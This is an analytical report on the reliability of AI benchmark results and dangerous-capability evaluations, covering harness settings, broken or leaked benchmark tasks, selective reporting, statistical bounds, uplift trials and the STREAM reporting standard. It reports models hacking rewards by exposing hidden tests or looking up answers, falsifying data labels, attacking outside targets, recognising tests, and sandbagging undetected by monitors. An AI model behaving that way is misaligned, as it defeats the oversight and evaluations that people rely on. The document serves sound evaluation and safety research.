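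The benchmark was ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, reports the results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In its Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations so that the model can keep using its earlier work.

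| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored 34 points higher in the Provider Adapter harness with reasoning effort set to none than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. An error bar based only on the number of games would not capture a difference of this kind.

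OpenAI had already argued that the Standard harness understated its models' capabilities. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, which OpenAI published in July 2026, reports that Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, rose from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games when OpenAI kept the model's reasoning and condensed its history. The official harness had discarded the reasoning after every move and eventually discarded the oldest moves too. OpenAI's products use both settings, so the higher score is probably a better guide to what its customers will get. ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as a way to compare models from different companies under the same conditions, and it now publishes both results with labels.

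Both positions are reasonable, but a table that mixes the two harnesses serves neither purpose. OpenAI's launch page put Astra's 99.9%, from OpenAI's own harness with two changed settings, in the same row as Sol's 7.8%, from the Standard harness. A footnote disclosed Astra's setup but left readers to infer that Sol had not had the same advantage. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the comparison spread widely and admits that TNW's launch coverage had repeated it without the caveat. In the like-for-like comparison, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which was already an enormous gap.

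Smaller test settings, such as turn limits, can also change a score. OpenAI built a test from 20 recent vulnerabilities in Chrome's JavaScript engine, on which Astra scored 39.0% and Sol 5.5%. Another footnote explains that a 300-turn limit had held Sol back, and that it scored 11.5% when it hit fewer limits. That reduces Astra's lead from about sevenfold to a little over threefold. The sampling error on Astra's score could also be as much as 21 points either way, because the test has only 20 vulnerabilities.

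### Faulty and leaked questions

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real software faults, and a model solves one when its fix passes hidden tests. OpenAI created the benchmark in 2024, after engineers removed bad problems from an earlier version, and developers soon reported scores on it with nearly every major release. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it would stop using the benchmark.

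OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In one, the hidden tests called a function named "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used another name would fail. The roughly 82 faulty problems made up 16% of the whole set. The best published score had reached 80.9%, so most of the apparent room for improvement may have been problems that no honest solver could be expected to pass.

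A model can still pass such a problem if it remembers the answer. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each problem. All three could reproduce some of the original repairs or problem details from memory. This is contamination, the presence of test material in a model's training data. It was especially harmful here because models that had seen a problem were more likely to pass tests that its description did not explain. A rising score could therefore result from more exposure to the benchmark.

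OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, then retracted the recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automated pipeline with a final human check flagged 200 tasks as broken, engineers judged 249 broken, and OpenAI estimated that about 30% are broken. Some hidden tests rejected good repairs, and others checked so little that an incomplete repair could pass. Insufficient checking was the most common issue for 9.4% of the tasks in the engineers' review and 4.1% in the pipeline's, the largest difference between the two reviews.

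Some faults raise the score and others lower it, so a reader cannot correct it by adding a few points. The best models had reached 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, at least ten points of that score must come from broken tasks, where a pass may reflect a lenient test, a lucky guess or a remembered answer. The earlier audit of SWE-bench Verified was unlikely to find lenient tests, because it covered only problems that o3 often failed, not the easier ones that models usually pass.

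Models can also find the answers during a test. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports an experiment at Cursor, which sells a coding tool and its own models. Agents often looked up the published fix on the web or in the project's history. When Cursor blocked both routes, several recent models scored noticeably lower on SWE-bench Pro. Cursor's own model lost the most, a result the company has little reason to invent. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark after it found models copying solutions.

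New or secret questions are the obvious remedy. OpenAI's Chrome test used vulnerabilities from the previous three months for this reason. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reported in July that NIST has begun a programme that tests models on data their developers cannot see. However, secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to find faulty questions. Both SWE-bench audits depended on people being able to read the tasks.

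### How to count cheating

Evaluators must decide how to score an attempt in which a model reaches the right answer by a forbidden method. In June 2026, METR (2026) published three estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon that differed only in how these attempts were scored. The time horizon is the task length, measured by how long a skilled person would need, at which the model has a 50% success rate.

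| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the secret tests, and in another it extracted source code containing the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness. METR also believes that the prompts and the wording of the tasks affect how often models cheat, so a developer could change the score without changing the model or the scoring rule.

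Each rule has a defect. Counting cheating as failure treats a model that took a shortcut as if it could not have done the work. Counting it as success credits the model with 270-hour software tasks when it may only have found a flaw in the test. Excluding those attempts left METR without data on several of the longest tasks, which is why the upper limit under that rule exceeds a year. The interval of 5 to 40 hours under the usual rule does not include uncertainty about which rule is best.

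The cautious way to count cheating depends on the claim. A developer advertising its model's abilities should count cheating as failure, because this gives the lower figure. But if the developer is arguing that the model is too weak to be dangerous, that lower figure helps its case. METR considered none of its three estimates robust. It concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models, but it based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied.

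When correct answers can take many forms, developers often use another AI model as the judge, which makes the judge part of the scoring rule. OpenAI used its own GPT-5.4 to grade both its models and Anthropic's on a set of health questions. Using the same judge for every model makes the scores easier to compare, but that judge can still prefer one company's style. Researchers often don't report how much such judgments vary. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) audited papers from 2024 to 2026 that used AI judges to compare systems. Of the papers to which the question applied, about 46% reported any uncertainty and about 20% reported any replication.

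### Choosing which scores to publish

A developer can run every test correctly and still mislead readers by publishing only the best results. Suppose it trains 27 equally good variants of a model and tests each on a different random set of 500 questions. If each score has a standard error of 2 points, the highest will on average be about 4 points above the variants' true accuracy. An ordinary confidence interval around the highest score will not reveal this bias, but retesting the winner on new questions removes it.

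*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which users choose between the answers of two anonymous models. It found that Meta had tested 27 private model variants there before releasing Llama 4 in April 2025. The Arena let a few favoured companies do this and publish only the result they liked. Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked at Cohere, which enters its own models in the ranking. The paper recommended that the Arena permanently publish every submitted score and limit how many variants a company can test at once.

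Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, later confirmed part of the story. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes him as saying that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. No single model available to customers produced all the scores in such a table.

Comparisons in older launches had simpler faults. In *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (July 2024), Chan showed that Anthropic had compared Claude 3 Opus with the scores OpenAI published for the original GPT-4 in March 2023. OpenAI had since released GPT-4 Turbo, which beat Opus on more than half of the benchmarks on which both had been tested. OpenAI then reported a score of 88.7% on MMLU for GPT-4o, which had been allowed to reason step by step, while the rival models in the comparison had not. Under the rivals' conditions, it scored 87.2%. Chan did not think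 such comparisons were necessarily deliberate, since developers update their models often and outsiders struggle to keep track.

Some of this has improved. OpenAI's table for Astra compares it with recent rivals, explains many of the differences in settings, and includes tests that Astra lost, such as Humanity's Last Exam, where it scored 57.2% against 65.0% for Claude Fable 5.1. OpenAI also discloses that each score is the highest at any level of reasoning effort. Outside groups now run more comparisons of their own. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* uses one setup for every model, although this cannot fix the benchmark's broken tasks. But unequal settings can now make a larger difference to a score. Astra gained 37 points from its favourable harness, compared with the 1.5 points GPT-4o gained from its favourable prompt in 2024.

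Some evidence also suggests that developers do not routinely inflate their scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared estimates of model ability from nine benchmarks that leading developers had reported with estimates from ten that they had not. If developers trained for the reported tests or published only flattering ones, their models should look stronger on the first group, but the study found no statistically significant difference. Nineteen benchmarks are too few to detect a small bias, and an average over many models could hide a case like Llama 4. Still, the result makes it unlikely that selective reporting explains most of the measured progress on benchmarks.

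### The minimum evidence, and the wording without it

A developer that publishes a score should be able to produce the evidence in the left-hand column below. If it lacks an item, it can still publish the score but has to make a weaker claim. Even with all of this evidence, the score supports a claim only about what the questions measure, which for GPQA was answering science questions and not "reasoning". The figures for models A and B are invented.

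| Evidence | Claim it helps to support | Wording still permitted without it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of questions, any grouping among them, and a confidence interval | "A answers about 72% of questions of this kind" | "A answered 360 of these 500 questions correctly" |
| An interval on the gap, paired where both models took the same questions | "A outperforms B" | "A scored 72% and B 69%; we have not tested whether the gap is due to chance" |
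| The model version, harness, effort and limits used for each model | "A outperforms B under the same conditions" | "A scored 72% in our setup; B's developer reports 69% in its own" |
| An audit of the questions and tests | "A repaired 72% of the faults" | "A's repairs passed the benchmark's tests for 72% of the faults" |
| Checks for leaked answers, in training and during the test | "A can repair faults it has not seen before" | "A passed 72%, and may have seen or looked up some of the answers" |
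| The rule for cheating, and the score under other reasonable rules | "A's time horizon is about 11 hours" | "A's time horizon is about 11 hours under a rule we have not disclosed, and could be far longer under another" |
| The number of variants and runs, and how the developer chose among them | "A scores 72%" | "A's best result was 72%, from an unstated number of attempts" |

Some of the permitted wordings are embarrassing enough that few marketing departments would publish them. A developer that finds the wording unacceptable can usually obtain the missing evidence for much less than it cost to train the model. Its records should already include the number of runs and the harness settings.

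OpenAI states on its launch page that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". The published evidence supports that score for Astra at high effort in a harness that preserved its reasoning. Astra scored 62.7% at maximum effort in the Standard harness, where GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8%.

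## Evidence that a model is not dangerous

A high score shows that a model can do a task, at least under the conditions of the test, but a low score may reflect either a weak model or a weak test. To rule out a dangerous capability, a developer has to show that its test would have revealed the capability if the model had it.

Showing that a model is dangerous takes much less evidence than showing that it is not. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI reported that its experts had tested GPT-6 Astra against a hardened web browser. Astra found previously unknown flaws and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the host computer. This one success proved that it could do so. If Astra had failed, OpenAI would still have had to ask whether it had given the model enough time, the right tools and competent instructions.

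Developers can easily move from saying that they did not find a capability to claiming that the model lacks it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that the company had seen no evidence of Astra concealing its reasoning inside ordinary-looking text. A later passage of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that the company's evaluations indicated Astra was "not able to perform" such concealment. This stronger claim is justified only if those evaluations would have detected the ability in a model that had it.

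### Zero successes in n trials

Suppose testers ask a model to do something dangerous n times and it fails every time. If its true success rate is p, the probability of that result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the success rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model fails all of 50 trials, its true success rate could still be as high as 5.8%. A model with a higher rate would succeed at least once in more than 95% of such tests. If the model fails all of 300 trials, its true rate could be as high as 1%. After n failures in n trials, the upper bound is about 3/n for large n, so halving it takes twice as many trials.

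The formula assumes that the trials are independent and that the model has the same chance of success in each. Testers who produce 300 prompts by rewording ten ideas have run something closer to ten trials, for which the bound is 26%. The formula also assumes that the trials resemble what real users will do, which is usually the weaker assumption. An attacker keeps trying until something works, rather than picking prompts at random from the tester's list, and can then repeat or share what worked.

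Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, ran one of the larger tests in Astra's card that found no failures. Astra produced no false data labels in 20,000 runs of a simulated research task, which puts the upper bound on the rate at 0.015%. But the prompts in those runs explained the harm that inaccurate data would do. Without that explanation, Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. The bound therefore applies only to one task with one kind of prompt, and even a rate of 0.015% would mean 150 cases in a million runs.

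OpenAI also tested whether Astra would attack forbidden targets when its assigned hacking problem was extremely hard. It planted two vulnerable services near the problem as honeypots, or decoys. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on them in 55.4% of runs at maximum reasoning effort, and Astra never did. OpenAI advertised the result on its launch page as "0% of cases", but cautioned in the system card that a zero rate on two planted services does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary elsewhere.

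The UK AI Security Institute's results in the same card show that the caution was justified. The institute gave Astra difficult hacking challenges in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to be available by accident. Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 samples, including attempts to slip harmful code into open-source software. When the institute ruled out internet access more explicitly, the number fell to 2 of 500. More runs of OpenAI's honeypot test would have lowered its upper bound but would not have revealed this behavior.

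### Elicitation and repeated attempts

Poor elicitation usually makes a model look weaker than it is, which helps a developer that wants to rule out a danger.

A model's chance of success depends heavily on how many attempts it gets. If it succeeds with probability p on each attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. At a 15% success rate per attempt, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is about 80%. The same model would fail all ten about 20% of the time, so a short test with no successes is weak evidence that a model can't do the task.

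| Failures, with no successes | Upper bound for one attempt | Upper bound for ten independent attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 45% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 1.0% |
| 20,000 | 0.015% | 0.15% |

Attempts at the same task are often not independent. A model that always solves 15% of the tasks and never solves the rest scores 15% however often it tries, so developers should run the extra attempts rather than calculate their effect from the single-attempt score. Extra attempts also help an attacker only if he can recognise a success. Someone attacking a computer knows at once whether the attack worked, but a novice with ten laboratory protocols may not know which one is right, and each wrong one could take him weeks to try.

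Two cases from 2025 show how large these effects were. Google DeepMind first gave its model a single attempt on its only test of AI research ability and reported a score of about 0.15. It later recalculated the score to allow for multiple attempts and got about 0.72. Anthropic ran part of RE-Bench, METR's set of research-engineering tasks, and measured 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 for Sonnet 3.7. METR had already obtained 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6 on the same tasks. Anthropic cautioned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, but the difference between their scores for Sonnet 3.6 was ten times the difference Anthropic measured between the two models.

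Practice has since improved, though unevenly. OpenAI now reports some attack results over 1, 10 and 15 attempts. In one test, the security company Gray Swan hid malicious instructions in material that the model had to read. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for Sol. If every scenario were equally hard and the attempts were independent, Astra's rate for a single attempt would be only about 0.6%, so reporting that rate alone would have made the model look much safer.

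In tests of dangerous knowledge, models do not always get the same resources as human participants. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's evidence on Claude Mythos 5.1, examined an automated task in modelling and designing biological sequences. Anthropic gave human participants two to three hours, and gave the model two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and a million tokens (units of text). The reviewers estimated that the humans had 2 to 10 times the model's resources. The reviewers were not certain that this had lowered the model's score, but they asked Anthropic to raise the budget, show how the score changed with it, or justify the limit.

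### Human baselines

A model's score on a dangerous-capability test means little unless readers know how people score on it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, gives an invented example in which science undergraduates average 60% on a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting. The developer registers in advance that a model score below 60% will count as strong evidence against expert-level ability, while a score of 60% or more will count as weak evidence of that ability and lead to further tests.

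Failing a test is good evidence that a model is not dangerous if the test is easier than the dangerous task. A model that cannot pick the right answer from a list probably can't guide a novice through a real experiment. Failing a very hard test is much weaker evidence, since the model might still be able to help with an easier task that is dangerous.

Developers' best models now fail few easy biology tests, which leaves developers with less evidence that the models are not dangerous. By 2025, one model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of practical troubleshooting questions. Developers can write harder tests, but failing a harder test rules out less capability. They can also rely on a comparison with an older model, as Anthropic did when it judged Claude Opus 5 against Mythos 5. But Anthropic had called its finding on novel weapons "a much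 less clear judgment than for previous models" in *Claude Fable 5*, its card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

The baseline also depends on how much help and time the humans get. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not consult colleagues. A team with a week would have scored higher. For a rule-out claim, a low human baseline is the cautious choice because it makes the model easier to flag.

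### Uplift trials

An uplift trial compares a group that has the model with a similar group that does not, to measure how much the model helps people. This bears more directly on a safety claim than any score the model gets by itself.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports the largest public trial in a physical laboratory. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks modelled on the steps for producing a virus. They had 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

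Four people with access to the models (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, compared with five people without access (6.6%). Nine successes are far too few to show that the models were useless. The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate by about three quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half.

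The researchers had expected 18.8% of people to finish without the models and 40.4% to finish with them. Far fewer did, which by their calculation left the trial with only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other results suggested that the models helped a little. The group with the models did better on four of the five individual tasks and grew cells successfully about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to the models multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it carries less weight than the main comparison, and the interval includes the possibility of no benefit. Their conclusion that the models gave a modest benefit without substantially raising completion seems fair.

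The wording of a developer's threshold can decide whether such a trial passes. With a threshold of a ten-percentage-point rise, these results would have passed, because the interval for the difference ends at about seven points. But when only 6.6% of people succeed unaided, a model could double the success rate and still raise it by less than ten points. A developer that expects few successes should also limit the ratio of the aided success rate to the unaided rate.

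The trial's conditions further limit what it can show. Participants had four hours of training in using the models, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image for analysis. The researchers bought the materials and set up the laboratory, so the trial did not measure how difficult those steps would be. They warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate, and the models they tested are now several generations old.

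Zhang and colleagues got a very different result on computer-based tasks. Novices with access to models answered about 4.2 times as accurately as novices with only the internet, with an interval from 2.6 to 6.9, and beat the experts on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline. The study was smaller, with 57 participants, who necessarily knew which group they were in. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, so more skilled users could probably have got better results.

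The two studies do not contradict each other, because carrying out a procedure takes more than knowing it. But a developer could choose whichever kind of test suited its claim. A developer that cites the laboratory trial can claim at most that mid-2025 models probably did not raise novices' success on such tasks by more than about 2.6 times. This finding is useful, but it does not show that the models provided no uplift.

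### When a model recognises the test

An AI model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, unlike Volkswagen's diesel cars, which engineers programmed to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them. If a model recognises tests, its good behaviour in them is weaker evidence of how it behaves at other times. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, as Vishwarupe and colleagues quote it, concludes that reliable testing before release "has become harder to conduct" and that models now distinguish tests from real use and change their behaviour accordingly.

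Test recognition can weaken the zero-success bound. Suppose a model behaves well in 300 runs but recognises the test in half of them. If recognising the test is enough to make it behave well, only the other 150 runs count as evidence about ordinary use, and the upper bound rises from 1% to 2%. If it recognises the test in all 300, the runs provide no bound. Testers cannot easily count the runs to discard, because they normally detect recognition by reading the model's written reasoning, and a model may recognise a test without writing that down.

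Apollo found such statements in 41.1% of Astra's samples at the second-highest level of reasoning effort and 50.6% at the highest, compared with 27.7% of GPT-5.5's samples at the second-highest level. Apollo had three days for its tests and concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against its alignment.

OpenAI tried to make its test harder to recognise by using real work. It took 54,218 past coding tasks from inside the company, kept each conversation up to its final turn, and had Astra and Sol produce new endings with simulated tools. Its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of cases, against 2.8% for Sol, which could have explained why Astra behaved better. But when OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had shown this awareness, Astra still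 had about 57% fewer serious flags. This is good evidence that Astra behaves better than Sol on this kind of work, though the models may sometimes have recognised the test without saying so in their reasoning.

*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* criticises the honeypot test more harshly, calling the situation contrived and noting that Astra reasoned about how it would be graded in at least half of the runs. OpenAI replies, in effect, that this reasoning was mostly about whether the task was deliberately impossible, which is different from spotting the decoy. The critic also suggests that Astra may be choosing not to write down its suspicions. That is possible, and OpenAI itself warns that such reasoning may not stay visible. But if written suspicion and its absence both count against a model, no test of this kind could count in its favour.

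A model that recognizes a test can also look more dangerous than it is. In the UK institute's simulations, Astra often considered whether the environment was fake, and sometimes correctly identified inaccuracies in it. If it attacked only targets it rightly believed were simulated, the attacks would be weaker evidence of what it would do in reality. The institute notes, however, that other companies' models have acted outside their permitted scope after wrongly describing parts of a real environment as simulated.

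A model can distort capability tests by sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming. When OpenAI instructed Astra to sandbag, the model could do so without being caught by monitors designed to detect this. If such monitors detect nothing, that is therefore weak evidence that a low score reflects the model's real ability, though this test does not show that Astra ever sandbags unprompted.

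### Two defaults for unsettled cases

Evidence of this quality often does not settle whether a model is dangerous, so the developer needs a default. It can treat the model as safe until tests show it to be dangerous, or as dangerous until tests rule the danger out. A developer that presumes the model is safe benefits from a weak test, because the test finds nothing. Presuming danger gives the developer a reason to run a better test, since the restrictions stay in place after a weak one.

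OpenAI used the second default for Astra. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out "Critical" capability, the highest level in its framework. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, and extended its monitoring to all use of Astra as an agent, including in training. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that development would slow until the right safeguards were in place. OpenAI confirmed on 1 September that Astra was Critical and released it two days later. If OpenAI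 had waited for confirmation before acting, it would have spent more than three weeks developing a Critical model without those controls.

Anthropic took the same approach in 2025 with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4. It could not rule out that the model gave meaningful help with weapons, so it released the model with the stricter safeguards designed for that case. It now does this routinely at CB-1, the threshold for known weapons. For example, it released Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the same protections as Opus 5, "treating it as having CB-1 capabilities".

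Anthropic was unsure whether Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons, and decided that it had not. Outside reviewers agreed that the model was probably below the threshold but were less comfortable with the evidence, which depended heavily on the judgement of possibly fewer than ten experts. Only three gave feedback on chemical weapons, and Anthropic disclosed no independent assessment of this risk.

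A model below the CB-2 threshold can still be harmful. Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" but placed it below the threshold. The definition has also changed. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' policies, reports in *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* that the earlier text described help for moderately resourced teams with expert support, while the newer text requires a model that could stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification. On an ordinary reading, the newer wording describes a rarer ability, so ruling it out gives less reassurance about lesser kinds of help.

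### Stronger proof for greater harm

Developers have a good reason to demand more evidence as the possible harm grows. Suppose attackers will make N attempts with a model, each attempt succeeds with probability q, and each success does harm H. If restricting the model would sacrifice benefits worth B, release is worthwhile only when

N × q × H < B, or q < B / (N × H)

If the harm is ten times as large, the tolerable success rate is a tenth as large. Since the upper bound on that rate after n trials without a success is about 3/n, the developer needs about ten times as many such trials. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* applies a similar logic to safeguards, requiring them before deployment for a "High" model and also during development for a "Critical" one.

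The obvious objection is that caution can also do harm, and a developer that counts only the harm from release will always conclude that it should wait. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that Astra's safeguards might wrongly slow or stop legitimate tasks, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. OpenAI expected more of these disruptions at launch than it ultimately wanted. Some of them could weaken security, because defenders could use the same abilities to find flaws before attackers do.

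Strict proof can also be impossible to obtain. If the tolerable success rate is 1 in 10,000, proof requires about 30,000 trials with no successes. An automated test might run that many, but Hong and colleagues needed eight weeks and a fully equipped laboratory to get results from 153 people. For a large enough catastrophe, no practical test could satisfy the formula, so requiring proof would amount to a ban. The formula also relies on guesses. Nobody knows how many people will try to misuse a model, and a small change in that estimate can reverse the result.

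These objections are strongest when a developer must choose between full release and no release, and much weaker when it can respond to doubt with a filter or restricted access, because it then gives up less benefit. Anthropic's treatment of CB-1 fits this reasoning, since its protections already exist and applying them to one more doubtful model adds relatively little burden.

CB-2 is the harder case because a novel weapon could do more damage than a known one. That argues for stronger proof, but Anthropic gives its models the benefit of the doubt here. It could defend this by arguing that very few groups are able to attempt such a weapon, that its CB-1 protections already block much of the relevant help, or that the further restrictions would be very burdensome. Each argument concerns a quantity in the formula, and readers cannot judge whether the lower standard is justified unless Anthropic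 estimates that quantity at least roughly.

A developer that treats its model as dangerous still has to show that the safeguards work, which is another claim that something will not happen. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for Sol. The prompts were deliberately difficult, and Astra's classifiers and account monitoring add further protection, so the remaining 8.5% is not the rate at which real attackers would succeed. To estimate that rate, testers would have to attack the whole system repeatedly, as persistently as a real attacker would.

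## Reporting the evidence, and what reviews of published cards found

A developer can run a good test but report too little in the card for readers to judge the result, for instance by omitting who graded the answers or how well human experts did. STREAM, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, is meant to prevent this. McCaslin and colleagues published it in August 2025 after consulting 23 experts from governments, AI companies, universities and civil-society groups. It covers benchmark tests and consists of 28 criteria, a method for scoring cards against them, and a three-page template for developers to fill in.

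### What STREAM requires

| Category | Criteria | What the developer has to report |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Who might misuse the model and how, which scores would indicate danger or its absence, and a sample question |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | The number and format of the questions, the origin of the answer key, and how reliable the grading was |
| Model elicitation | 3 | The version tested, the safeguards switched on, and the prompts, tools and limits |
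| Model performance | 3 | Typical or best scores, their uncertainty, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline performance | 5 | How people did on the test, or why there is no human comparison |
| Results interpretation | 5 | The conclusion, what would have changed it, and how the developer reached it |

Some criteria are alternatives, so no single test has to meet all 28. For example, a developer has to describe its human graders or its AI judge, whichever it used.

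Each criterion has a "minimum" and a "full credit" level. A card earns half a point for supplying everything in the minimum, and a whole point if it also supplies all or most of the items listed for full credit. For uncertainty, the minimum is a confidence interval or an equivalent, and full credit also requires the number of test runs. Extra detail can't make up for a missing minimum item. McCaslin and colleagues consider a card open to independent scrutiny only if it earns full credit on every criterion.

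The threat relevance criteria require a developer to describe the misuse it is worried about. In one of the standard's hypothetical examples, a small group with about $15,000 to spend, and nobody trained beyond an undergraduate science degree, tries to make a dangerous pathogen. The developer assumes that laboratory technique is a major barrier for this group, so it tests whether the model can troubleshoot experiments. Because the assumption is stated, a reader who thinks that obtaining materials is harder can dispute it. The developer must also publish a sample question and answer, with the dangerous parts redacted if necessary. One hypothetical sample hides the pathogen and the procedure but still shows that a high-scoring answer included about 600 words of protocol steps and that the question was of medium difficulty for the test.

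When an AI model grades the answers, the developer gets full credit only if it compares the model's marks with those of human experts or another automated grader, or explains why it did not. In the standard's example, three microbiologists regrade a random sample of 192 of the 1,920 answers, and their marks correlate with the automated ones at about 0.8.

The elicitation criteria rule out phrases such as "custom fine-tuning" that don't describe the data or method. An invented results table shows why these details matter. One model scores 47.3% under standard conditions, 52.6% with better supporting software, and 63.7% when it also has more computing resources and the developer keeps the best of five attempts. If experts average 62%, as in another example, the model is either well below them or slightly above, depending on which row the developer reports. The standard also encourages developers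 to give the highest score alongside the average, since a single dangerous answer may be enough to cause harm.

Under results interpretation, the developer must report how long its safety team had to consider the results before release, and whether anyone disagreed about them. In the example, three of eight team members disagree with a "Medium Risk" rating, an outside panel upholds it by two votes to one, and the company keeps the rating but brings forward the next evaluation. Developers must also predict how much better the model might perform within three to six months, as users find new ways to get more out of it. If anyone can download the model's weights, the forecast must cover 12 to 24 months.

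Another criterion is whether the developer stated a falsification condition and registered it beforehand. The invented developer gave the British and American AI institutes a list of five warning signs and promised to raise the model's risk rating if at least three appeared. One sign is a rise of 30 percentage points or more in novices' success rate. If a model raised that rate from 7% to 60% but showed none of the other signs, the developer could leave its rating unchanged.

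STREAM presents this condition as exemplary because the standard grades only the reporting. A developer could get a perfect score with a badly designed test if the card gave readers enough information to find the faults. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge this and warn against using the standard to judge whether a model is safe.

The scoring counts only what appears in the card. A developer gets no credit for expert scores that a benchmark's designers published in their own paper unless the card includes them. Applied more widely, this rule would count against Anthropic's habit of splitting its reasoning between documents. In the September 2026 card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic attributes its higher estimate of risk from misaligned behaviour to "increased uncertainty" and refers readers to its August Risk Report, whose public version is redacted. Still, referring readers to another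 document is a smaller fault than omitting the information.

STREAM does not fully cover uplift trials or red-teaming, which often matter more to a safety claim than benchmarks do. Vishwarupe and colleagues later aligned their 2026 claim inventory with STREAM. NIST invited comments until the end of March 2026 on AI 800-2, a draft of preliminary best practices for automated benchmark tests of language models and AI agents.

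### When outsiders cannot see the evidence

Some details, such as the prompts that got around a model's refusals, would help an attacker. STREAM lets a developer leave these out without losing credit if it shares them with an independent party, such as a government AI security institute, and says so in the card. The independent party then supplies an attestation, a signed statement that it has seen the withheld evidence.

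The value of an attestation depends on what it says. A statement that the institute tried both the developer's prompts and its own, and that its own did no better, is evidence that the elicitation was good, whereas a statement that it received the developer's prompts confirms only that they exist. STREAM requires the statement to be relevant to the missing detail but does not specify what it must cover. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation whose staff helped write the standard, could supply such statements. It assesses models before release, including GPT-5.6 Sol, and published a report on GPT-5.5 independently of OpenAI.

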